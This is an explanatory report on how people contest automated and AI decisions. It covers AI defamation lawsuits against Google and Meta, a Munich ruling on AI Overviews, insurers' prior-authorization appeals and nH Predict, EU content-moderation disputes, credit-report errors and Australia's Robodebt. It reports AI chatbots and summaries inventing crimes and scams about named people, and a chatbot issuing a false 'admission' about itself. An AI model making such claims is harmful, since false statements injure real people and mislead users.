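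Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has sued Meta and Google over statements made by their AI systems. Meta's AI had placed him at the January 2021 riot at the US Capitol, and the company settled within four months and took him on as an adviser. Google is still contesting his suit, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, which Judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss in July 2026. The suit lists 22 statements that Google's AI made between August and October 2025, including invented accusations of rape and an invented criminal record. Google does not argue that the statements are true.

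Because Starbuck is a public figure, he must prove *actual malice*, meaning that the people responsible knew the statements were false or recklessly ignored whether they were. His complaints to Google are therefore important evidence. He publicly alerted the company in December 2023, when its chatbot Bard linked him to a white supremacist. An employee wrote to him and tried to help, but told him two months later that she had failed and had resigned. He sent two letters to Google's lawyers in summer 2025, before any of the 22 statements appeared.

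It is less clear what a company learns from such a complaint. Someone who complains to a newspaper points to a particular article. Starbuck's first warning concerned a different accusation, made by an older chatbot, and the judge had not seen what the 2025 letters said. She still held that the warnings might support his case. A sensible rule would require a company notified of one invented crime to test whether its model produces other false claims about the same person.

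Google replied that Starbuck had misused its tools to produce the statements and that his lawsuit "fails to name a single person who was actually misled", according to *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit* (Brittain, 2025). Starbuck says that two people approached him about such answers. He also relies on an answer generated by Google's AI, according to which it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and its makers had deliberately biased it against him. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses this unusual attempt to use a chatbot's "admission" against its maker.

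Google objected that Starbuck can't call its AI unreliable and then rely on the AI's incriminating output about itself. The objection is strong, because models often produce false descriptions of how they work. But at this stage Delaware judges ask only whether the alleged facts are possible, so Judge Adams let the claim stand. She also declined to consider Google's disclaimers until there was evidence of which users had seen them. Starbuck can demand documents at the next stage, and Google's logs would be far better evidence of what each user read than the AI's output.

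### Wolf River and the customers who left

Unlike Walters, Wolf River has customers who say they believed the statement and took their business away. Before suing, the company tried Google's correction tools without success, according to Deccan Herald's *Who pays when AI is wrong*. In its lawsuit, filed in March 2025, the company also asks for the false statements to be removed (Minnesota Lawyer's *Solar firm sues Google over AI-generated false claims* (2025)). The company put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million.

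So far the two sides have argued mainly about which court should hear the case. In January 2026 a federal court sent it back to the Minnesota state court because Google had tried to move it too late. In mid-November, 報新聞 could find no ruling on whether the statements were defamatory, and no award of damages in any of the five disputes it followed. Hood never sued, mainly because of the cost.

American law generally protects websites from liability for what other people post. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* (2026) argues that this protection should not cover AI answers, because the AI company helps create the text.

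### Must users check for themselves?

LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, has given the fullest answer to the companies' defence. In May 2026 it barred Google from repeating false claims about two publishers in its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. When a user typed one publisher's name, Google's software suggested adding the German word for "scam". The summary then began by confirming the suspicion. It had mixed up the publishers with other firms, and the first source it linked to did not mention the publishers.

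Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that a speaker is responsible for a false statement even if the audience could disprove it with further research. German law already holds newspapers responsible for a false front-page headline even when the article inside is accurate. The court added that the summaries would be much less useful if people had to check every link. It also found that the text contained no warning that it might be unreliable.

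Google also argued that the text was gone. After the complaint, new summaries appeared with a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm. The court still saw a risk of repetition, because Google had made no binding promise and could not rule out that its algorithms would show the old claims again. Each breach of the order can now cost Google up to €250,000. The publishers did not have to predict every future wording, because the order refers to the summaries they had saved.

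The ruling treats the summaries as Google's own statements, which *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* (Vetrugno, 2026) identifies as the unusual part. Otherwise, the publishers would have had nobody to sue, because none of the linked websites had made the accusation. Google said it disagreed and planned to appeal, according to *When AI commits character assassination* (Xpert.Digital, 2026).

A company can't check billions of answers in advance, and if it had to pay for every mistake, it might refuse to discuss living people at all. The Munich court allowed for this by not deciding whether the duty to check begins only after a complaint. The publishers had complained twice. Google first replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that email address, and three weeks later it asked for more information. A duty that starts with a complaint is a reasonable compromise if the complaint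 reaches someone who can act on it, but it doesn't help people who never find out about the false statement.

### Wikipedia and Grokipedia

An encyclopedia article at least gives everyone the same text to argue about. If the accusation against the accountant appears on Wikipedia, anyone can usually remove it, and the site's rules require editors to immediately delete damaging claims about living people that lack a good source. The site discourages her from editing an article about herself, but she can ask volunteers to change it on its public discussion page, though they may refuse. The page's history keeps every version, with the time and the account that made the change, so she can usually prove what the article contained on a given day.

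In October 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its model Grok. Readers can't change the articles directly, but soon after the launch xAI let them suggest edits, which Grok accepts or rejects, and they could look up its decisions and reasons. Grok can answer quickly and keep answering for as long as a dispute lasts. But someone who disputes a false accusation would be asking the model that wrote it to judge the objection, and the model may repeat its mistake. On Wikipedia, that person can look for a second editor who knows more about the subject.

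| | Who can see the correction? | Who decides? | Does anyone tell earlier readers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Anyone, in the page history | Volunteers, in public | Only editors who follow the page |
| Grokipedia | Readers who look up the suggested edits | Grok | No |
| Chat assistant | Usually only the company and the person who complained | The company | No |

A public edit history doesn't ensure that people who read a false statement will return and see the correction. In 2005 a Wikipedia article falsely linked the American journalist John Seigenthaler to the Kennedy assassinations for about four months, and copies stayed on other websites after editors had fixed the original. AI summaries have the same problem. Search Engine Journal reports that Google no longer shows a false summary connecting the Canadian musician Ashley MacIsaac with criminal offences, but his lawsuit alleges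 that he had already lost a concert because of it.

Companies that run assistants could correct false statements more effectively than an encyclopedia, because they often know who received an answer. If OpenAI upheld the accountant's complaint, it could search stored conversations for the accusation and send those users a correction. The search would intrude on private conversations, and it would miss people who had deleted their chats or used ChatGPT without an account. A correction would also remind people of a rumour they might have forgotten, so the accountant should decide whether the company sends it.

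## How often do challenges succeed, and does the system get repaired?

Some of the best figures on challenges come from American health insurance, where few people appeal but most of those who do succeed. Medicare Advantage is the private alternative to Medicare, the public insurance for Americans over 65 and some disabled people. Its insurers often require *prior authorization*, which means a patient's doctor must get approval before providing a treatment. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research organisation KFF, counts 52.8 million prior authorization decisions in 2024. Insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests, and patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of those refusals. The *overturn rate*, the share of appealed decisions that insurers changed at least partly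 in the patient's favour, was 80.7 percent.

These totals mix decisions by people and by software. Some insurers use AI to review requests, but the official data don't show which treatments insurers refused or whether software played a part. Appeal and overturn rates also vary widely between companies. Members of Kaiser's plans appealed 1.6 percent of refusals and members of CVS's plans appealed 19.9 percent, while overturn rates ranged from 51 percent at Kaiser to 95.5 percent at Centene.

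For 2025, insurers had to post some of their figures online for the first time. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) puts the overturn rate at 67 percent in Medicare Advantage, 47 percent in Medicaid managed care (which covers people on low incomes), and 43 percent in the Affordable Care Act's insurance marketplaces.

The difference between 81 and 67 percent is not good evidence that anything changed between the two years. The 2025 figure covers only non-urgent requests to six large insurers, and KFF weighted each insurer by its number of members, not its number of appeals. Suppose two insurers have the same number of members, and one reverses 90 percent of 9,000 appeals while the other reverses 40 percent of 1,000. Together they reverse 85 percent of appeals, but the average weighted by members is 65 percent.

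### What an overturn rate proves

Of every 1,000 refusals in 2024, patients and doctors appealed 115. The insurers reversed about 93 of those, or 81 percent, and upheld 22. Nobody reviewed the other 885, so the overturn rate does not show what share of all refusals were wrong.

Assume for now that every appeal reached the right answer. If all 885 unreviewed refusals were correct, 93 of the 1,000 were wrong, or 9.3 percent. If all 885 were wrong, the total is 978, or 97.8 percent. In general:

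share appealed × share overturned ≤ share wrong ≤ 1 − (share appealed × share upheld)

For 2024 the lower limit is 0.115 × 0.807 = 0.093, and the upper limit is 1 − (0.115 × 0.193) = 0.978. The range is this wide because the outcome is unknown for cases that were never challenged, just as a bank can't tell how the applicants it refused would have repaid.

The true figure depends on who appeals. Suppose two insurers each refuse 1,000 requests and decide every appeal correctly.

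| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 133 | 600 |
| Wrong refusals appealed and reversed | 93 | 93 |
| Correct refusals | 867 | 400 |
| Correct refusals appealed and upheld | 22 | 22 |
| Overturn rate | 81% | 81% |

Insurer B makes more than four times as many mistakes as Insurer A, but the two report identical statistics. Patients appeal 70 percent of A's wrong refusals and only 16 percent of B's. A's patients may appeal more often because their doctors employ staff to handle appeals. Some of B's patients may be too ill to argue, some may assume that the insurer knows the rules, and others may pay for the treatment themselves.

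A high overturn rate is still a warning, because it means the insurer usually ends up agreeing with the people who object. It gives little information about those who don't object, who may have stayed silent because the refusal was correct or because they didn't know how to fight it.

A reversal doesn't always mean that the first decision was a mistake. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked documents that the doctor supplied later. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) gives another possible explanation, which is that insurers would rather give in than risk an outside review. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds a refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent body, and losing there lowers the insurer's public quality rating. An insurer that expects few appeals might find it cheapest to refuse freely and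 concede whenever somebody objects. Medicaid managed care and the marketplaces have no automatic outside review, which may partly explain their lower overturn rates.

The same KFF analysis gives figures for three kinds of care after a hospital stay, taken from two government reports on requests in June 2024. The last two columns below are calculated from the first three, again on the assumption that appeals reach the right answer.

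| Type of care | Requests refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals successful | Refusals reversed | Possible share of wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% | 13–77% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% | 13–82% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% | 17–99% |

The overturn rate for nursing facilities is more than twice as high as the others, but the share of all refusals that insurers reversed is similar in the three rows. The nursing facility rate could be high because insurers decide those requests badly, or because only patients with very strong cases appeal.

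### Checking the decisions that nobody contested

An operator can narrow the range by reviewing a random sample of uncontested decisions. Suppose doctors examine 400 of the refusals that nobody appealed in 2024 and judge 80 of them, or 20 percent, to be wrong. Applying that rate to all the unappealed refusals and adding the known reversals gives an overall error rate of 0.093 + (0.885 × 0.20) = 0.27, or 27 percent. Allowing for sampling error, the true rate could be anywhere from about 24 to 30 percent, a far narrower range than 9 to 98 percent. If each review took half an hour, the sample would take 200 hours, a small expense for a national insurer.

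The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) had billing experts and physicians review a random sample of prior authorization requests that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers had refused in the first week of June 2019, whether or not anyone had appealed. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) estimates that 13.3 percent of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules (95 percent confidence interval 8.9 to 19.3 percent).

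That is much lower than the overturn rate, which KFF puts above 80 percent in every year from 2019 to 2024. Yet only 2.8 percent of all refusals were both contrary to the coverage rules and reversed within three months, so about four in five of the wrongful refusals were still in place at that point. The insurers reversed every wrongful refusal in the sample that patients or doctors appealed.

The sample also suggests that some reversals are not corrections of errors. In 2018 insurers reversed about 5.7 percent of their refusals on appeal, twice the 2.8 percent that the inspector general classed as wrongful and reversed a year later. But the margins of error are wide enough that nearly all the reversals could have been corrections. The inspector general's standard is also open to dispute, because insurers may apply some clinical criteria of their own and the official guidance was too vague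 to establish whether each of these refusals broke the rules.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The best-known dispute about software in Medicare Advantage concerns nH Predict, which predicts how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital. Its owner, naviHealth, belongs to UnitedHealth, one of the two largest Medicare Advantage insurers. Patients and families of deceased patients sued in November 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth used the tool in place of doctors to refuse care. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* recounts an earlier investigation by the health news site STAT, which reported that managers had set staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the length the algorithm projected.

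UnitedHealth denies that it uses the tool to decide coverage. In the Becker’s article *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson for its subsidiary Optum says that staff use the tool as a guide to the help a patient may need, and that coverage depends on official criteria and the patient's plan.

The complaint alleged that nH Predict had an error rate of 90 percent, because patients who appealed won about that often. It also said that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. These figures establish only that at least 0.18 percent of the refusals (90 percent of 0.2 percent) were wrong, and the true share could be almost anything above that.

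Later evidence is stronger but still doesn't isolate the software's effect. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) found that naviHealth handled half of all requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility in June 2024. It refused 14 percent, compared with 11 percent where insurers decided for themselves and 9 percent at other contractors. When patients appealed naviHealth's refusals, insurers reversed 97 percent of them. Becker's reported in *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* that UnitedHealth reversed 99.7 percent of its appealed refusals. The inspector general concluded that some patients had not received necessary care at first, and questioned whether insurers were training and supervising their contractors properly. Connole reported in a trade digest that AHIP, the insurers' trade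 association, objected that the reports ignored wide variations in the cost and quality of care after a hospital stay.

These figures concern admissions, whereas STAT's story was about how long patients could stay. naviHealth also refused a far higher share of requests for other kinds of care, including 73 percent for long-term care hospitals and 68 percent for inpatient rehabilitation. UnitedHealth gave the court sworn evidence that naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict for either. A company can evidently refuse many requests without this algorithm, so a high refusal rate is weak evidence that the algorithm is responsible.

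The lawsuit may eventually reveal how the tool worked. *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) explains that federal law blocked several of the claims, but those for breach of contract survived. UnitedHealth's documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, so the plaintiffs can argue that the company broke that promise if software made the decisions. In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents going back to 2017, including those on how nH Predict works, whether its makers meant it to replace doctors' judgement, how the company rewarded the relevant staff, and what its internal AI review board had found. The company does not have to hand over the source code or underlying data.

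The patients' lawsuit against UnitedHealth has moved slowly. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) reset the deadlines for deciding whether the case can proceed as a class action. The patients' lawyers want damages that include part of the premiums people paid, and *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) objected that UnitedHealth was raising a new defence to this too late. By then the suit was almost three years old, and the court had not yet ruled on whether the software had decided anyone's coverage.

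### Social media posts and accounts

Online platforms receive far more appeals than insurers do. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, users can complain to the platform and then go to an independent dispute body. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms, and the platforms reversed 30 percent of them.

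Those 165 million are a tiny fraction of all moderation decisions. InfoCom's *Δύο χρόνια Πράξη για τις Ψηφιακές Υπηρεσίες* (2026) reports that platforms made more than nine billion in the first half of 2025. At that pace they would make 36 billion in two years, so users appealed roughly one decision in 200 and platforms reversed roughly one in 700. Platforms made most of the decisions on their own initiative, which at this scale requires software. The appeal figures don't separate automated decisions from human ones.

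Very few of these disputes reach an independent body. The largest published set of results comes from Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers April 2025 to March 2026. The centre received more than 24,000 disputes, had the power to consider about half of them, and made 10,285 decisions. It could review the content in only 2,907 of the decided cases, and disagreed with the platform in 59 percent of those. It disagreed in 63 percent of cases where the platform had left reported content up, 52 percent where the platform had removed it, and 35 percent of the few account suspensions it could examine.

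In the other 7,378 cases the platform didn't supply the content, and the centre decided for the user by default. Nobody had checked whether the platform was right in these cases, so it would be misleading to count them as successes and say that users won 88 percent of the time. The problem was worst for suspended accounts, where the centre received enough information to review fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 eligible disputes. Some platforms said they couldn't find the content, although users had given all the details the platforms had agreed were necessary.

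Platforms don't have to act even when a user wins on the merits. Eder, Russo and colleagues, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, report figures from User Rights, a Berlin dispute body where two of them work. The final result matched its recommendation almost 90 percent of the time at TikTok but only about 13 percent at Meta's platforms. A spokesperson for Appeals Centre Europe told Gazeta Prawna, in *Przybywa skarg na działania platform, pozasądowy organ ma pomóc*, that platforms had carried out about half of its decisions in 2025, though the centre says it still doesn't receive consistent data.

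Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, point out that platforms pay the eleven dispute bodies' fees whichever side wins, and argue that this rewards the bodies for handling many cases rather than for handling them well. A body that wants more customers also has some reason to rule in users' favor. These incentives are a reason to have outsiders recheck a random sample of rulings, though they don't show that any of the bodies is biased.

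### Errors in credit reports

Americans dispute about 8 million credit-report entries a year, according to the estimate by Stewart cited earlier. These disputes concern the data behind a decision, so they don't show how often a lender's model was wrong.

A 2012 study by the US Federal Trade Commission shows the value of checking people who haven't complained. The commission helped 1,001 consumers go through their credit reports line by line. About 26 percent found and disputed a possible error serious enough to affect their credit score, and the credit agencies changed the reports of roughly four in five of them, or around one in five of all participants. The corrections changed the scores of 13 percent of all participants and moved 5 percent into a better risk category, perhaps getting them a cheaper loan.

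Success rates can also change sharply even when the data may not have changed. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which passes complaints to the three big credit agencies, found that the agencies reported giving relief in nearly 25 percent of certain complaints in 2019 but less than 2 percent in 2021. Credit files can't have improved enough in two years to explain that drop. The bureau found that the agencies had stopped giving substantive answers to many complaints they suspected third parties had sent. An organisation can lower its overturn rate by rejecting more challenges, so regulators shouldn't treat a falling rate as proof of better decisions.

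### From one reversal to a repair

After someone wins a challenge, the operator has to find out whether the mistake could have affected anyone else. The inspector general's 2022 report contains several examples, most involving claims that insurers processed with ordinary software or by hand.

In one case, an insurer refused to pay $336 for a cancer patient's radiation treatment because an employee had overlooked the approval in the file. This was probably a one-off mistake, and correcting the payment may have been enough. In another, the insurer's software misread the dates of an approval and rejected a $668 bill for radiation therapy. The doctor's office sent a screenshot of the approval, and the insurer paid and updated its software. The update would protect later patients but wouldn't help earlier ones with the same problem.

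A third insurer did look for similar cases. Its software was supposed to send a bill to an employee if the provider had more than one taxpayer number. Because of a programming mistake, the software chose a number itself. It chose the wrong one for a physical therapist, who then appeared to be outside the insurer's network. The insurer paid the $108 and found that the same fault might have affected 163 other bills. It discovered the fault only because the inspector general had happened to sample the case, not because the therapist had complained.

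Sometimes the software works as intended and the rule is at fault. One insurer's criteria required an X-ray before an MRI scan, so it refused an MRI to a 69-year-old whose hand still hurt five months after a fall. The reviewing physicians explained that an X-ray can miss damage to small bones and ligaments. The insurer approved the scan on appeal. But if it kept the rule, the next patient with the same injury would be refused and have to appeal too.

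To find such patterns, staff need to record why they reversed each decision, in enough detail to group similar cases. "New evidence" is too vague, but "X-ray rule, hand injury" would let them search for every patient affected by that rule and reopen their cases without waiting for anyone to appeal. The inspector general's 2026 report describes a pattern that deserves this kind of search, in which insurers refused 40 percent of requests for skilled nursing care from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11 percent from everyone else.

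Before changing a rule or model, the operator can test the new version on old cases, including refusals that were correct. A version without the X-ray rule might approve many scans that patients didn't need. After the change, the operator should check a new random sample of refusals. Counting appeals isn't enough, because the number may also fall when people give up on appealing.

Dispute bodies could help platforms in a similar way. Eder and colleagues suggest that platforms use well-reasoned rulings to adjust the thresholds of their automated systems and retrain their moderators. Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with 70 percent of platforms' decisions to leave up content reported as hate speech, which came to about 1,000 posts. Hughes (2026), its chief executive, argues in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* that such patterns matter because the law also requires the largest platforms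 to find and reduce systemic risks. A regulator could therefore ask Meta what it changed after losing hundreds of similar disputes, even though none of the rulings was binding.

### Robodebt

The Australian government lost individual cases over its Robodebt scheme for years but kept using the same method. The scheme began as a pilot in 2015, and from 2016 the government used it on a large scale to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits.

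Australians on benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight, and the law based each payment on that fortnight's income. But the tax office usually had only a total from each employer, often for the whole year. Robodebt's software divided this total evenly across the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman was unemployed and on benefits for the first half of the year, then found a job that paid A$2,000 a fortnight. She earned A$26,000 that year, so the software treated her as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she had correctly reported nothing. It then calculated that the government had paid her too much. Michigan's fraud system had the same flaw with quarterly wages.

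The department had compared tax and benefit records before, but its staff had usually looked into the differences. Under Robodebt, people had to explain the differences themselves, often by finding payslips from several years earlier. If they didn't reply or couldn't find the payslips, the department used the average to calculate a debt. At the height of the scheme it sent about 20,000 letters a week, roughly as many as it had previously sent in a year.

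Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that using averages this way did not appear lawful. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a long-serving member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, reached the same conclusion in a case where a person had challenged a debt. He ruled that an average could not by itself prove that someone had been overpaid in a particular fortnight, and that the department had to prove the debt. He ruled the same way in several more cases that year, and other tribunal members also rejected debts based on averages.

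These rulings had little effect on anyone else. Each applied only to the person who had appealed, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at this first level. The department did not appeal to the tribunal's second level, which did publish its decisions. It recalculated the debts of the people who had won and went on averaging everyone else's income. The government did not renew Carney's appointment when it ended that September.

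A 2017 review by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, didn't stop the scheme either. The Ombudsman criticised the unclear letters and poor service and recommended improvements, but did not challenge the legality of averaging. People affected also organised online and collected hundreds of stories of false debts.

The scheme ended after two women took the government to the Federal Court. In 2019 the department cancelled Madeleine Masterton's debt before the court could rule on it. Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the department had taken, then brought a second case. While the government was preparing its defence, its own Solicitor-General advised that the method was unlawful. In November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer rely on averages alone. Days later, two years and eight months after Carney's first ruling, it agreed to a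 court order declaring Amato's debt invalid.

The government reopened the other cases only after that. In May 2020 it promised to refund A$721 million. In a class action, the Federal Court later found that the government had demanded about A$1.76 billion in invalid debts from about 433,000 people. In 2023 a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called the scheme "crude and cruel". It had heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves following debt demands. In 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

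The royal commission recommended that the tribunal publish its first-level decisions and that the department set up a system to flag important rulings to senior lawyers. Both measures would have helped in 2017, but they wouldn't have been enough, because the department had already gone ahead despite its own legal warning. A stronger rule would require an agency that loses on a point affecting many people to either appeal promptly or stop using the method until a court has decided.

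### Individual rights, audits or collective action?

Lawyers and researchers disagree about whether the law should mainly give people the right to contest decisions or mainly require someone to inspect the system. When Colorado replaced its AI law, it moved away from requiring inspection and towards giving people the right to contest decisions.

The argument for individual rights is that a decision can be wrong about someone even when the system is accurate on average. An auditor who finds an error rate of 2 percent may reasonably approve the system, but that doesn't help a woman who lost her income because of one of those errors. She also knows things that no auditor would think to look for. An individual right lets her act without waiting for a regulator to take an interest, and it requires an official to respond to her. Robodebt supports this argument, because Carney identified the illegality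 in a single person's case, while the Ombudsman examined the whole scheme and did not address whether it was legal.

Supporters of audits reply that rights mostly help people who use them. In the inspector general's sample, about four in five wrongful refusals were still in place after three months, although every patient could have appealed. The burden of appealing also falls on people who are ill, poor or frightened, and each of them has to prove the same fault again. An audit can find errors nobody has noticed and cover people who never open their letters. But its results depend on who commissions it, what data they can see and which questions they ask.

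A class action lets thousands of people with small claims share the cost of one case, and a court can force the operator to hand over records that none of them would obtain alone. In Australia, a class action won compensation for people who had never challenged their debts. But class actions are slow, as the patients suing UnitedHealth have found, and the parties may settle before a court decides whether the operator's method was lawful. They also work badly when each person's case depends on different facts.

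How much individual challenges and system repairs can each achieve depends largely on whether the errors have a common cause. Suppose an insurer issues 100,000 refusals and, as in the inspector general's estimate, 13,300 are wrong and patients get 2,800 of those reversed within three months. If half of the remaining 10,500 come from one bad rule, such as always requiring an X-ray first, an audit of a few hundred refusals should reveal it, and the insurer can reopen about 5,250 cases at once. If the other 5,250 come from lost faxes, unusual illnesses and careless reading, changing a rule won't fix them, and a person will need to look at each patient's file again.

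For systems that make many similar decisions, audits should come first, since they can correct thousands of errors without requiring thousands of people to complain. But an operator shouldn't be able to offer an audit in place of an appeal. A legislature could connect the two by requiring an operator to investigate the whole system after, say, ten reversals on the same ground, and to tell everyone whose case it reopens. The threshold would need to be a number of reversals, not an overturn rate, because an operator can lower the rate by turning down more appeals. The operator could also avoid reaching ten by recording similar reversals under different grounds, so someone outside the organisation would have to check how it classified them.
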